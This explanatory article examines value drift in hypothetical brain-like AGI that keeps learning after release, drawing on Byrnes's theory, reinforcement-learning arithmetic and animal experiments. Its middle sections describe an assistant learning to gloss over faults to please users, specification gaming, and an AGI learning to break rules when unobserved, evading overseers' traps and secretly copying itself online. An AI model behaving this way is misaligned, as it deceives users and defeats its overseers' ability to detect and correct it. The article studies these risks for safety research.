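# Value drift in brain-like AGI that keeps learning after deployment

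## What is brain-like AGI, and why does its learning not stop at release?

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn and think on the same principles as the human brain. Artificial general intelligence means an AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people and societies do. Most of the theory of brain-like AGI comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he asks how anyone could use such a system safely, which he calls an open technical problem.

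An animal's brain keeps revising what it knows and likes for as long as the animal lives. A brain-like AGI would do the same, even after its developers had tested and deployed it. This can lead to value drift, which is change over time in what the system wants. A system that wanted the right things at release might want different things a year later, even if nobody had tampered with it.

### Two subsystems

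Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems according to whether each part "learns from scratch". A part that learns from scratch initially produces useless noise and becomes useful only as its memory fills during the animal's life. A neural network with random starting weights and a blank flash drive also fit this definition. He estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He calls these parts the Learning Subsystem, and the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. The genome more or less completely determines the Steering Subsystem's wiring, including reflexes such as vomiting and the innate drives that make pain bad and food good to a hungry animal.

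In the machine version, programmers would write most of the Steering Subsystem as ordinary code. Its central piece is the reward function, which scores what is happening as good or bad. Programmers could choose any reward function, and Byrnes argues that the wrong one would produce an AGI callously indifferent to human welfare. They would not write the contents of the Learning Subsystem, which include a world-model (the system's store of concepts and predictions about how things are) and a value function (which estimates how much reward a thought or plan will lead to). Byrnes locates desires in the value function, which the reward function trains.

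This division makes it hard to explain how innate reactions respond to learned concepts, as they must when someone feels shame in front of a colleague they admire. Nothing in the hypothalamus represents debt, popularity or soy sauce. Each brain learns such concepts during its own life, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent them. Byrnes proposes that the brain has a set of learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one takes activity in the Learning Subsystem as input and learns to predict one innate signal, such as the signal for a sweet taste, goosebumps or tears. The value function is the Thought Assessor that predicts overall goodness, or "valence".

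### One thought through the loop

When a person passes a café and sees a cake in the window, their cortex might produce the thought "I'll go in and have a slice." This is one of many thoughts they could have within the limits set by their world-model. Someone at a desk in Boston, for example, cannot sincerely think that they are scuba diving off Madagascar.

The Thought Assessors then score the plan. One predicts sweetness within minutes, another predicts salivation, and the value function guesses that the plan is good. The Steering Subsystem combines these scores with its own information about blood sugar, pain or nausea to produce a verdict. Sometimes it uses the value function's guess unchanged, and sometimes it overrides the guess. Byrnes suspects that it usually does something in between, perhaps taking a weighted average. The verdict would then be v = w·g + (1 − w)·s, where g is the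 learned guess, s is the Steering Subsystem's own calculation, and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the guess. Nausea makes s strongly negative, so even the plan of eating cake becomes unpleasant. An override can also make something more appealing. An animal that has learned to expect something bad from an intensely salty taste may seek it out when its body runs short of salt.

If the verdict is good, the thought persists, activates the muscles and leads to the next thought. If it is bad, the cortex drops the thought and tries another, such as going to the gym instead. Either way, the system learns. The Thought Assessors adjust their predictions towards the signals that actually arrived, the cortex becomes more likely to produce thoughts that score well, and the world-model corrects its predictions of sensory input. If the cake turns out to be stale, the thought of going to that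 café will be a little less attractive tomorrow.

Engineers call this arrangement actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. The actor proposes actions, the critic judges them with a learned estimate, and the system plans with a model of the world. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes classifies brain-like AGI as a type of this system that nobody has invented yet. He expects its safety problems to have more in common with those of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, than with those of large language models.

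The Steering Subsystem is a set of fixed rules that turn inputs into outputs. It has no understanding of the world and no goals for the future, so Byrnes warns against picturing it as a supervisor watching over a clever pupil. Its rules could give a high score even to the thought "I will alter my own Steering Subsystem."

### How solid is the picture?

No brain-like AGI exists. The closest existing systems are model-based learners in games and robotics. The best-known researcher with a similar goal is Yann LeCun, whose proposed route to AGI "substantially overlaps" with Byrnes's view, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk. Byrnes reluctantly forecasts superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, but adds that it could come sooner or later. Many AI researchers expect large language models to reach AGI without a brain-like architecture. If they are right, as the essay also points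 out, we can learn little about AI safety from Byrnes's model of the brain.

The neuroscience is his own synthesis of a large literature, and the Asterisk essay calls it "far from validated in its details", though its author largely agrees with him. Two findings fit it well, although neither shows that the cortex starts out empty. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as a theory of elaborate innate steering would predict. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a sung note matches a remembered tutor's song, and they respond differently when the bird sings to a mate, so reward in that brain depends on a comparison with something learned.

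That last claim is the one neuroscientists and psychologists dispute most directly. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, his notes on the 2026 revision of the series, Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among the claim's supporters. He lists most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, as opponents, along with the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. They hold that evolution built specialized content into the mind. Both sides can explain why a foal walks within an hour of birth. Evolution may have pretrained its learning circuits, or, as Byrnes thinks, reflexes in the brainstem may do the walking while the cortex is still useless. The dispute matters for value drift because a cortex with built-in content might have some preferences anchored by something other than reward. On Byrnes's account there is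 no such anchor, and even compassion and the love of justice trace back to innate drives, as do a hunger striker's wishes for both freedom and food.

A second dispute is over whether intelligence requires a body. Some researchers hold that it does, which would make a brain-like program on a chip a confused idea. Byrnes replies that Christopher Nolan (1965–2009) had quadriplegia all his life and still became an acclaimed author and poet. He adds that if some feature of bodies does matter, engineers could give the AGI a virtual or robotic body.

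### No line between training and use

Developers of language models first train a model by adjusting billions of numerical weights, then release it with the weights fixed. Brains keep learning throughout life, which is called continual learning, and Byrnes holds that any system that deserves to be called "brain-like AGI" would do so too.

He explains the difference with an example from economics. Suppose a system has learned that demand curves usually slope down, so a higher price for labor should mean fewer jobs, and then reads that many studies find no unemployment from minimum wages. It works out a subtler view that accommodates both claims, and from then on it builds on that view. A brain-like AGI does this in the same way whether it meets the contradiction a month before release or a month after. In a language model, training changes the weights before release, but after release the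 model can reconcile the two claims only in its activations, the temporary state of its computation over the current text, and its weights stay the same.

This contrast is slightly oversimplified, because people also hold things in mind briefly without storing them, much as a language model holds a conversation. Neuroscientists still debate how short-term memories become lasting ones, but people do form lasting memories every day. A person who lost that ability would have complete anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories.

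Today's AI developers regard the lack of continual learning as a shortcoming. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a researcher's blog post, describes a growing sense that this is one of the areas where AI differs most from people. Some people at the leading laboratories expect to close the gap soon. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the problem may be easier than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. So systems that keep learning in use could be developed in a different way from the one Byrnes has in mind.

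Release would still be a distinct commercial step, because training a brain-like AGI from random weights to competence would cost far more than running it afterwards. A company would therefore train it once and copy the result. Byrnes compares this to duplicating a skilled adult a thousand times and sending the copies to a thousand jobs. Each copy would need to learn more on the job, and each would learn different things. One might spend its first year with chemists and another with debt collectors. Whatever the company had established about the original would be true of every copy at release, but the company would have to establish it again for each copy as it learned.

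### Why keep the learning, then?

Byrnes calls continual learning "bad for safety" but also essential for capabilities. He explains the safety problem by analogy to a new president who sincerely wants to serve the people and never become corrupt. On the day she is sworn in, she can give an honest accountant her bank passwords with instructions to report anything suspicious, and she can arrange regular meetings with a level-headed friend. These measures help at the margin, but they don't let her dictate what she will want after years in office. An AGI that is trying in good faith to be ethical and helpful is in the same position. Byrnes answers "Maybe! Hopefully!" to the question of whether it will still be trying after six more months of reading books, having ideas and meeting new situations.

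Like Byrnes, *Position Paper* (2025), which argues against expecting perfect alignment from AGI, warns that an agent's initial values could change as it learns from a complex environment. Both arguments show only that such a change is possible. The comparison with a president shows that good intentions today may not last, but it doesn't show how often they fail, and many people keep their main commitments for decades. It also understates what engineers could do, since they might be able to pause an AGI, copy it or restore an earlier version from a saved snapshot, and nobody can do that with a president.

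Byrnes argues that a brain-like AGI would keep learning after release because a system that invents technologies or runs a company for years must build on its own discoveries. He considers it more plausible that one algorithm does this throughout than that engineers solve the same problem twice, once for training and once for use. He allows that some other design might accumulate knowledge differently, but he doubts that it would escape the safety problem, because whatever let the system keep developing new ideas would make it equally hard to guarantee that a safe system stayed safe.

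### What counts as value drift

A system that learns will behave differently over time, but much of that change in behavior doesn't come from a change in its values. Suppose an AGI orders medicines for a hospital and wants the patients to get well. If it concludes from a new trial that a common drug does harm, it will stop ordering the drug because its beliefs have changed, though it still wants the patients to get well.

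Suppose the administrators praise the system every month that spending falls. After a year, it wants low spending for its own sake, strongly enough to leave a ward short of what it needs. This new desire is the clearest case of value drift. One way to tell a new desire from a new belief is to give the original system all the evidence that the later one has. If the two then make the same choices, only beliefs have changed. Drift in this sense need not be for the worse, since people's values can improve as they grow up.

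According to *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025), research on continual learning has concentrated on models that learn to recognize new categories without forgetting the old ones. Tests of this ability don't measure a system's goals, so a system could pass all of them even if its goals had changed.

A harder case arises when a desire stays attached to the same concept but the concept comes to cover different things. In Byrnes's model, a system can only want things that its world-model has a concept for. For example, nobody likes football before having some idea of what it is. The hospital's AGI may go on wanting patients to be "well" while it develops a theory of health far more detailed than its makers', in which a patient kept permanently calm by sedation counts as "well". Comparing the system with its earlier self helps less here, because the earlier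 self lacks the ideas needed to understand the new evidence.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for the question of how a concept should carry over to new circumstances. In episode *18* of the podcast AXRP (2022), he said that a car painted a new color is obviously still a car, but that in the hardest cases the basic categories themselves change and it is "really not clear what to do". Byrnes lists such "ontological crises" in *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of his series, among the obstacles to inner alignment, the task of getting a system's learned desires to agree with its reward function. Improvements to the world-model can cause such a crisis without any new reward.

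## How does reward keep changing what the system wants?

A brain-like AGI would keep correcting both its world-model and its value function for as long as it ran. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes attributes this to two separate algorithms, one that updates beliefs and one that updates desires. The second algorithm adds a desire when someone tries a new activity and loves it, and it can also remove one, as when a depressed person gets no pleasure from an old hobby.

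### The update rule

Byrnes takes the desire-updating algorithm to be temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, or something similar. Its simplest form fits on one line:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the current situation or, in Byrnes's model, the current thought, and V(s) is the value function's estimate of how much reward will follow from it. The system acts, receives the reward r and arrives in a new situation s′, whose estimated value is V(s′). The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. If γ is 0.9, a value one step away counts for nine-tenths as much.

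The sum r + γV(s′) is a better-informed estimate of what s was worth, because it includes a reward that has arrived. The term in brackets is the difference between this estimate and the old one. It is positive if things went better than the system expected and negative if they went worse. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the system corrects in one update, and the arrow means the result replaces the old V(s).

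V(s′) is an estimate, so the rule learns partly from its own guesses. Dayan and Berridge (2014) point out in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that this makes learning inefficient at first, when the guesses are poor. They also note that the system stores only a number for how good something is, with no record of which outcome made it good.

This lets value spread backwards from an outcome to the steps that lead to it. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes gives the example of walking to a shelf for candy. After enough repetitions, he may walk there without thinking of candy, because the walk has become attractive in itself. If the candy gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, the value of the walk rises towards 0.9 even though walking itself brings no reward. He cites a 1982 experiment by Adams in which heavily trained rats kept working for an outcome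 that had lost its value to them. The hospital system that came to want low spending for its own sake could have acquired that desire this way.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an assistant inspects machinery and writes reports for its users. When it finds a fault, it can report the fault or gloss over it. At release, it values reporting at 0.8 and glossing over at 0.1, as its developers intended. Its users like good news, so their approval gives a reward of 0.5 when it reports a fault and 0.9 when it glosses over one. The learning rate is 0.1, no later reward follows (so γV(s′) is zero), and the assistant tries both options equally often.

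After one trial of each, the value of reporting is 0.8 + 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.8) = 0.77, and the value of glossing over is 0.1 + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.18. The values after further trials are as follows.

| Trials of each option | Report the fault | Gloss over it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.770 | 0.180 |
| 5 | 0.677 | 0.428 |
| 9 | 0.616 | 0.590 |
| 10 | 0.605 | 0.621 |
| 20 | 0.536 | 0.803 |

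Glossing over becomes the more attractive option at the tenth trial. Nobody has tampered with the assistant, and it has learned nothing new about machinery. If it never tries glossing over, the value of that option stays at 0.1.

The values drift towards whatever the reward function rewards, even if that is the wrong thing. After n trials, the value of reporting is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9ⁿ and the value of glossing over is 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ. The developers' starting values affect only the terms that contain 0.9ⁿ, which shrink by a tenth with every trial and are close to zero by the fiftieth. The two values therefore approach 0.5 and 0.9, the rewards for each action.

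### Fitting the flaws

Specification gaming means earning reward in unintended ways by exploiting gaps in how the designers defined it. *The technical alignment problem*, by Byrnes, gives several examples. An automated search for image-recognition programs produced one that inferred the labels from where the images were stored on the hard drive. A program learning to play Tetris survived indefinitely by pausing the game. Byrnes argues that no principled line separates a clever solution from a loophole, since both meet the written specification in a way its author hadn't thought of. Developers who reward ingenuity should therefore expect both.

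A more capable system could exploit more loopholes in its reward function. If human approval is part of the reward, Byrnes writes, an AGI could score higher by kidnapping people's families to force them to approve. He invites readers to propose any reward function for human well-being and promises to explain how an AGI could game it. This challenge doesn't prove that every reward function can be gamed, but the burden of proof does seem to fall on anyone who claims to have written one without loopholes.

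He uses "over-sculpting" to mean updating the system's desires until they fit the reward function's flaws as well as its intended content. Under-sculpting is the opposite error, where the updating stops so early that the desires fail in new situations.

Over-sculpting resembles overfitting, in which a statistical model first learns the real pattern in its data and then the noise. If the resemblance were close, the early updates would instill the intended desire and only the later ones would spoil it. In 2020 the researcher John Wentworth sketched a hopeful picture like this, in which the intended desire has an advantage because it is simpler than the unintended ones. Byrnes doubts that it is simpler, and compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". Both require a model of what the other person believes, but getting caught immediately and visibly annoys that person,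 so he expects a system to learn to avoid the annoyance first. Even the earliest updates would then instill an unintended desire. Neither view rests on an experiment, and the answer could differ from one desire to another.

### Rule-breaking that nobody catches

Byrnes thinks nearly all the reward functions in use are flawed because they are "behaviorist", meaning that they depend only on the system's outward behavior and the state of the world. Examples include the score in a video game and a rating of a chatbot's answer. He is more hopeful about non-behaviorist rewards, which would also depend on what the system is thinking.

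In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that a behaviorist reward function cannot distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying. He imagines an AGI in a laboratory that sometimes breaks a rule in a small, deniable way, such as by leaving out something its supervisor would only just have wanted to know. Nobody notices, the task goes well and the AGI is rewarded, so it assigns a higher value to such omissions. With repetition, it learns that breaking rules without getting caught is generally good. The desire then spreads to larger breaches, and eventually the AGI would secretly copy itself onto the internet to gather money and power if it could do so safely. Byrnes sets the story during training, but a system that keeps learning could go through the same steps after deployment.

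Byrnes argues that catching and punishing the AGI more often, perhaps by setting traps that look like safe opportunities, wouldn't fix the problem, because the AGI would form one concept for getting away with a breach and another for getting caught. Falling into a trap would teach it that this particular act belonged under "getting caught", and it would still want to get away with the next one. He compares it to a prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes but would still leave if a riot left the gates open and a bus was waiting.

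Suppose an AGI gets a reward of 1 for breaking a rule unnoticed, −5 for breaking it and being caught, and 0 for keeping it. If overseers catch one breach in ten, the average reward for breaking the rule is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, and the AGI learns to break it. If they catch one in five, the average is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, and the AGI learns to keep the rule. Overseers who miss four breaches in five could therefore still teach it to keep the rule, as long as it can't tell in advance which breaches they will miss. If it can tell, it learns separate values for the two cases, which approach −5 for a watched breach and 1 for an unwatched one. A heavier penalty then lowers only the value of the watched breach.

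A commenter on Byrnes's essay made the related objection that AI assistants helping to oversee the AGI don't have to be perfect, only good enough that it can't systematically exploit them. The commenter also complained that Byrnes assumes the hostile system has perfect abilities and only the helpful ones have weaknesses. Byrnes revised the essay in response and now grants that such assistants might keep an AGI of similar ability from changing too far in this way. But he maintains that the AGI would still want to break rules whenever it was sure of getting away with it. His conclusion therefore depends on the AGI becoming better at predicting its overseers than they are at surprising it. He expects this of very powerful systems, which is plausible but remains a prediction.

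The commenter also doubted the step from small breaches to a bid for power. Developers base rewards on what happens within a limited time, so a scheme that pays off only years later would earn nothing in that period. The commenter therefore thought Byrnes should say that scheming might happen, not that such systems are doomed to it. Byrnes answered that an agent with a good world-model can plan far beyond its own history of rewards, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan. The reply shows that such an agent can make long plans, but not that uncaught omissions in a laboratory would lead to a bid for power.

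### What the drift depends on

In the worked example, the assistant tried both options equally often, which is a generous assumption. If it always chose the option with the higher value, it would never gloss over a fault, so the flaw in the reward would have no effect. The value of reporting would settle at 0.5, still well above the 0.1 for glossing over. But if the assistant glosses over even one fault in twenty, whether from curiosity or by mistake, the value of doing so passes 0.5 the seventh time, after about 140 faults, and from then on the assistant prefers glossing over. A system that foresaw this might deliberately avoid glossing over any faults.

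The value of an option may change even if the system has never tried it. The example treats the two values as separate entries in a table, but in a brain or a neural network, an update to one thought also changes the value of similar thoughts. Byrnes describes thirsty rats that had to learn from experience that concentrated sugar-water was worth seeking when thirsty, but sought very dilute sugar-water without any such lesson. This was probably because it tasted like plain water, which they had often drunk when thirsty. Similarly, an assistant that earned approval for leaving out cosmetic scratches might come to find leaving out cracks more appealing. Byrnes's story about rule-breaking relies on this kind of generalization when it moves from small omissions to large crimes. How far a value spreads depends on what the system treats as similar, a question he calls "a whole can of worms".

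Lowering the learning rate only postpones the change. With α at 0.01 instead of 0.1, glossing over becomes the highest-valued option at the 101st trial of each option instead of the tenth. For a system that handles thousands of faults a week, that delay hardly matters.

A capable learner might also come to pursue reward itself. The essay *Physics of RL* examines this possibility with a mathematical toy model in which reasoning aimed at reward competes with behavior that earns high reward without any thought of it. In the model, reward-seeking can win even when it starts out rare, provided that the training is diverse enough. A deployed AGI would meet very diverse tasks, so the result favors Byrnes's side, though the model describes an idealized learner, not a real one. A loophole in the reward does no harm if the system never finds it, and Byrnes concedes that reinforcement learning seldom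 finds the best possible strategy for earning reward, especially in an environment as complex as the real world.

Later rewards could also correct the earlier ones. The example assumed that nothing happens after the user approves, but a glossed-over fault may cause a breakdown, and the user may come back angry. If that anger adds a reward of −0.6 on average after discounting, the total reward for glossing over is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The value of glossing over then rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and stays below that of reporting. This correction works only if the anger reaches the system and the system connects it with what it wrote. When the harm falls on strangers, or comes years later from an apparently unrelated cause, the reward function doesn't register it.

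Continued learning can repair a bad value as easily as ruin a good one. Suppose the developers had mistakenly released the assistant with a value of 0.8 for glossing over and 0.1 for reporting. If users rewarded honesty with 0.9 and flattery with 0.5, then by the same arithmetic the value of reporting would overtake that of glossing over at the tenth trial. Stopping the learning at release would have preserved the mistake. Whether continued learning helps or harms depends on which is closer to what the developers wanted, the reward function or the released values.

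### When the body changes what an animal wants

Some changes in what an animal wants don't require the update rule. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, demonstrated this with twelve rats that had never been short of salt. Each time a metal lever came out of the cage wall with a distinctive sound, a tube then squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A different lever with a different sound came before a squirt of sugar water, and nothing followed a third lever. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

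After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe sodium shortage. The next day they presented the salt lever without any salt water. The rats approached it the first time it appeared, and within seconds they sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although they had only ever found such strong salt disgusting. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution again in the meantime.

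The update rule alone can't explain this. The rats had only bad memories of the salt lever, so its stored value should have stayed negative until they tasted the salt again and liked it. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates a cue's pull at each encounter, using what the animal has learned and the current state of its body. Their formula comes from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge, Tindell and colleagues, 2009) and adds log κ to the cue's learned value. When the animal is in the same state as when it learned, κ (kappa) is 1 and log κ is zero, so the value doesn't change. In a new state of need, κ grows, and a learned value of −2 becomes +3 if log κ reaches 5.

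Byrnes attributes the change to the Steering Subsystem. On his account, the rats' Thought Assessors predicted intense salt both before and after the injection. The Steering Subsystem has an innate rule that salt is good when the body lacks it, so after the injection it responded to the same prediction with a positive signal. In the formula v = w·g + (1 − w)·s, the innate calculation s became strongly positive while the learned guess g was still negative. The experiment is good evidence that an innate drive can reverse a learned aversion at once, but it doesn't show where in the brain the reversal happens.

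Earlier studies also support the finding from the twelve rats. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments in which salt-deprived rats drank a bitter or sour liquid because it had once come mixed with salt, even though they had not yet tasted salt while short of it. Byrnes raises another possible explanation, which he thinks is less likely. The rats may have occasionally been slightly short of salt while growing up, and may have learned from mildly salty food that salt helps. Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, a study of rats' dopamine neurons, describes it as the only known food that can punish or reward an animal depending on the state of its body.

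The rats' new liking for the lever appeared with the need and faded with it, so it was not value drift of the kind in the worked example. The same rats in the same bodily state would probably have made the same choice a month earlier. But anyone who had tested them only when they were well fed would have predicted the wrong behavior. An AGI could surprise its testers in the same way if its programmers gave it a drive that depended on, for example, its battery charge.

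A temporary need can also have a lasting effect, because it changes the signal that the update rule uses. In the same study, a salty solution pushed the activity of dopamine neurons below its resting level in ordinary rats, but in salt-deprived rats it produced peaks even larger than those for sugar. The reward function stays fixed, since the state of the body is one of its inputs. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models the effect by giving an ordinary reinforcement learner a drive that tracks how far the body is from balance. A rat that eats salt during a shortage therefore learns to value it more highly in that state.

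Innate drives do not change every learned value so quickly. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar-water and pull a chain for food pellets, then tested them when they were thirsty. The thirsty rats did not favor the lever unless they had already drunk sugar-water while thirsty. Byrnes suspects timing explains much of the difference. The salt lever appeared only eight seconds before the squirt, while Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He thinks predictions of bodily reactions such as nausea or salivation fade if the outcome is delayed by more than seconds, whereas the value function's general estimate of good and bad persists over many steps.

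Dickinson experienced this on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he set off cheerfully to find more watermelon and felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the fruit. In January 2026, Byrnes added that some bodily predictions in people seem to reach further ahead than this story suggests. If he is right about the general pattern, though, innate drives correct a plan mainly when its outcome is near. An AGI planning the next year would have to rely mostly on its value function, which every new reward can change.

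## How could new experiences and other people shift its values?

The inspection assistant's values drifted because its users' approval was part of its reward. Approval can affect people similarly because innate drives make other people's feelings pleasant or unpleasant to them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers giving a brain-like AGI similar drives, since in people they lead to compassion and respect for norms. But these drives also make people's desires depend on whom they spend time with, and an AGI that had them could be influenced in the same way.

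### Two rewards that come from other people

Byrnes calls these drives Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward is pleasure at the thought that a friend feels good, or displeasure at the thought that the friend feels bad. It becomes Approval Reward when the friend's feeling is about oneself. For example, Sam gets Sympathy Reward from knowing that his friend Zoe enjoyed a concert, and Approval Reward from knowing that she enjoyed his singing.

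Byrnes proposed in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) that one circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces both. Suppose Sam watches Zoe lose a game of chess. Innate detectors for faces, voices and touch signal that he is attending to a person. He has learned from his own defeats to associate losing with sadness, so he associates Zoe with sadness. The circuit turns this association into a reward. Its size and sign depend on whether Sam sees Zoe as a friend or an enemy, and on how strongly his body reacts to her, which roughly tracks how important she seems to him.

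The reward is roughly f × a × u, where f is 1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, a is the strength of the bodily reaction, and u is the pleasure or displeasure that the other person seems to feel. If Zoe's sadness is −1 and Sam's reaction to her is 0.8, he gets a reward of −0.8. If a stranger who stirs a reaction of only 0.1 is equally sad, he gets −0.1, and if an enemy who stirs a reaction of 0.8 is equally sad, he gets +0.8. The formula simplifies Byrnes's account, since he suspects that friends and enemies activate separate groups of cells with different effects.

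In an AGI, the programmers would write this rule and it would never change, but the system would learn all three inputs from experience: who its friends were, how much they mattered and what they seemed to feel. It could therefore get a different reward for the same act after a year with different people.

In Byrnes's model, a mere thought can trigger these rewards. For example, someone may realize an hour after a puzzling remark that it was a compliment, and feel pleased at that moment. *Social drives 1* uses the example of a spider to explain why brains might work this way. The genome can specify a detector for a large spider in view, but not for a spider that a person only infers is nearby. If only the sight were unpleasant, the person would learn to close their eyes to feel better. Byrnes proposes that a Thought Assessor learns to predict the innate reaction and can then trigger it by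 itself. A friend's suffering can therefore be unpleasant even when the friend is far away. Without this mechanism, he argues, people would soon unlearn the desire to help absent friends, because no reward would follow.

The circuit is hypothetical, and Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, nobody has found the cells that would distinguish friends from enemies. Research on pride offers some independent support for the behavior that the circuit should produce. Writing for the University of California, Santa Barbara, Estrada quotes Daniel Sznycer, lead author of a 2018 study, who calls pride an "internal reward" for acts that make others value us. His co-author Leda Cosmides adds that people can't just discover after the fact what brings approval. Cosmides rejects the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, so her view of pride doesn't depend on Byrnes's theory. In *Pride*, Tracy, Mercadante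 and Hohm (2023) likewise treat the emotion as the foundation for gaining social rank.

Sznycer's data also suggest a limit on how far the people around someone can reshape their pride. He told UCSB that Japanese participants' pride closely tracked the evaluations made by people in every other country studied, as well as by other Japanese people. Much of what people admire must therefore be common to many cultures. But the study compared countries at one time, so it doesn't show how much a person's pride changes when they move from one group to another.

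### Taking on the values of a group

Approval Reward leads people to adopt the norms of those they admire. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes points out that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds, whom they consider irrelevant. The norm could be honesty, ruthlessness or skill at skateboarding. People who think they are rebelling against norms have usually adopted other norms, perhaps from a historical figure or a film character.

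Byrnes thinks this influence extends to a person's self-image. Suppose someone likes reading in bed and walking alone. If their friends admire walkers and find readers embarrassing, they will probably see the walks as what they really want and the reading as a bad habit. With bookish friends, they would see it the other way round. In his account, thoughts about oneself are closely tied to how one looks to others, so they feel good when others would approve. The self-image then affects which desires the person tries to strengthen and which they would remove if they could.

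Other people could shift the system's values even when they are absent. Byrnes suspects that some people imagine how others see them 10,000 times a day and get a small reward each time. That number is a guess, but if imagined approval counts as reward, a few admired colleagues could influence a system far more often than they speak to it.

Two copies of an AGI with Approval Reward could start with the same reward function and the same desires, then come to value different things because they work with different people. Suppose one copy spends its first year with debt collectors who praise it for recovering money and laugh when it grants an extension. At first it may press debtors hard only to get praise. Later it may take pride in being tough and feel ashamed of leniency even when nobody is watching. Another copy, working with chemists who admire careful measurement, could come to take pride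 in accuracy.

### Two routes to pride

Byrnes describes two ways a man called Bob could become a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" route, his best friends and favorite celebrities think wine is wonderful. His friends enjoy hearing him talk about wine, and their pleasure rewards him. Later, just imagining their reaction rewards him, and he begins to take pride in his expertise.

In the "desire-first" route, Bob starts out loving the taste of wine. When he meets someone who is excited about wine, some of his excitement becomes admiration for that person. He then wants the approval of his new idols, and because they like people who know about wine, he becomes proud of knowing about it. Byrnes also suggests a more direct mechanism, in which Bob's excitement about wine spills over into his sense of what other people feel. Byrnes once thought this depended on a false belief that others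 share one's tastes, which an intelligent AGI would correct. He now leans towards explaining it as a kind of cross-talk between thoughts, which could persist in a system with accurate beliefs, but he is unsure of the details.

The two routes are the ends of a spectrum, and the risk of drift probably differs between them. If Bob's pride came from his friends, he could lose it when he started to admire people who drink only beer. If it came from his own enjoyment, new friends would affect it less, because he would still like the taste of wine and still be drawn to other enthusiasts. For the same reason, good company would have trouble correcting a bad trait that grew from an innate drive.

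Byrnes prefers the desire-first route for an AGI. He attributes his own scrupulous honesty to an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding, which gradually became pride in telling people the truth. With the person-first route, programmers could choose whose approval the AGI wanted, but not what it learned to do to get that approval. Byrnes expects it would learn to seem honest and avoid getting caught before it learned not to mislead people. He admits that his preference rests largely on introspection, and calls his attraction to the idea a gut feeling.

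### Who counts as someone to care about?

An AGI could keep its general desire that others not suffer but change its mind about who counts as "others". Byrnes thinks people have innate detectors that respond to faces, ways of walking, speech and soft touch. These reliably lead people to care about family members and not about bacteria, but they don't settle many other cases. Some people who regard bees as automatons start to care about them after reading a blog post or after their friends start to care, and others lose their concern in the same way.

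People can have a motive to stop sympathizing with others. Someone who sympathizes finds another person's suffering unpleasant, and they can end that feeling either by helping or by no longer sympathizing. Byrnes asks why anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend when they could look away. Part of his answer is Approval Reward, which makes people enjoy imagining themselves as compassionate if others admire compassion. He also mentions love and anxiety, which can hold a person's attention on something painful.

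Suppose the debt-collecting AGI also has Sympathy Reward. Distressed debtors make its work unpleasant, and its colleagues don't admire compassion. It could stop reading the part of each file that describes the debtor's family, or come to think of debtors as account numbers. It could also decide that debtors are unimportant or are really doing fine. Byrnes lists all these as ways people switch off sympathy, and adds that people can come to see a sufferer as an enemy. He thinks programmers could prevent that last change by making the AGI treat everyone as a friend. But he worries that leaving out a major human emotion such as spite might interfere with the AGI's ability to model what people feel.

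The AGI can also come to care about too many kinds of things. Byrnes's deliberately silly example is an AGI that diverts resources from people to the welfare of teddy bears. His real example is Blake Lemoine's attempt to help LaMDA, a Google language model, although people who think such systems might have feelings would dispute that example. He also speculates that adults in the ancient Near East responded socially to realistic images until a cultural change between about 1300 and 800 BC, which would explain why they fed and dressed statues of gods.

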